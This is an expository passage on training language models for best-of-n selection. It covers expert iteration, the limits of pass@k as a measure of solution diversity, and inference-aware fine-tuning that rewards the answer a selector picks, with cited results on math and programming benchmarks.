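The evidence on expert iteration is mixed. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the variety of solutions grew over the first two rounds and then shrank. In *OptProver* (2026), which trains a model to write formal proofs, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose over successive rounds, but by less each time. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains a model to shorten proofs, expert iteration did better than standard reinforcement learning with 32 attempts but worse with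 one.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found a similar contrast in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answers made its outputs more varied, while the reinforcement-learning method GRPO made them less varied. But the added variety did not improve coverage. Given up to four attempts at each hard problem, the fine-tuned model did 3 to 3.5 percentage points worse than the original.

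Rath and colleagues also point out that pass@k depends only on how often a model is right, not on how many different right answers it gives. The two trained models had almost the same pass@32 on school mathematics problems, but the GRPO model's correct solutions were 15% less varied in wording. If a new scorer rewards a different kind of correct answer, a high pass@k under the old scorer doesn't show that the network can still produce that kind.

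### Training for a selector that stays outside

Developers can also keep best-of-n in place and train the network to supply it with good candidates, instead of distilling the selection. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* by rewarding the answer that the selector returns, whereas ordinary training rewards each answer separately.

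If an answer is simply right or wrong and the selector can tell which, the aim is to raise the chance that at least one of n draws is right. This chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one draw is right. A small increase in p raises it by n(1 − p)^(n−1) times as much. With n = 32, that factor is 23 for a problem that the network solves 1% of the time and almost zero for one that it solves half the time. Training therefore almost stops raising p once the selector can reliably find a right answer, which leaves probability for other approaches.

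Variety is even more valuable if the scorer may change. Suppose half of future users will want A and half will want C, and each uses a scorer that favors the answer they want. A network that always answers C satisfies half of them, while one that gives A and C equally often satisfies 94% with best-of-4, because the wanted answer is missing from all four draws only 6% of the time.

Chow and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using competition mathematics problems. A version trained with the true reward raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, while standard reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. On programming problems, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1% with their method and fell to 59.8% with standard training.

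In practice, a selector often has to rely on a learned scorer that makes mistakes. For this case, Chow and colleagues trained another version with the same scorer that would later choose the answers. When the scorer chose from 32 candidates, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. Versions trained without that scorer improved much less.

The version that did best with the learned scorer did not significantly improve pass@32, so its gains came partly from adapting to that scorer. Some of the scorer's influence had entered the weights, even though selection still happened outside them. A developer who expects to replace the scorer would probably do better to train candidates on the true reward, even though accuracy with the current scorer would be somewhat lower.
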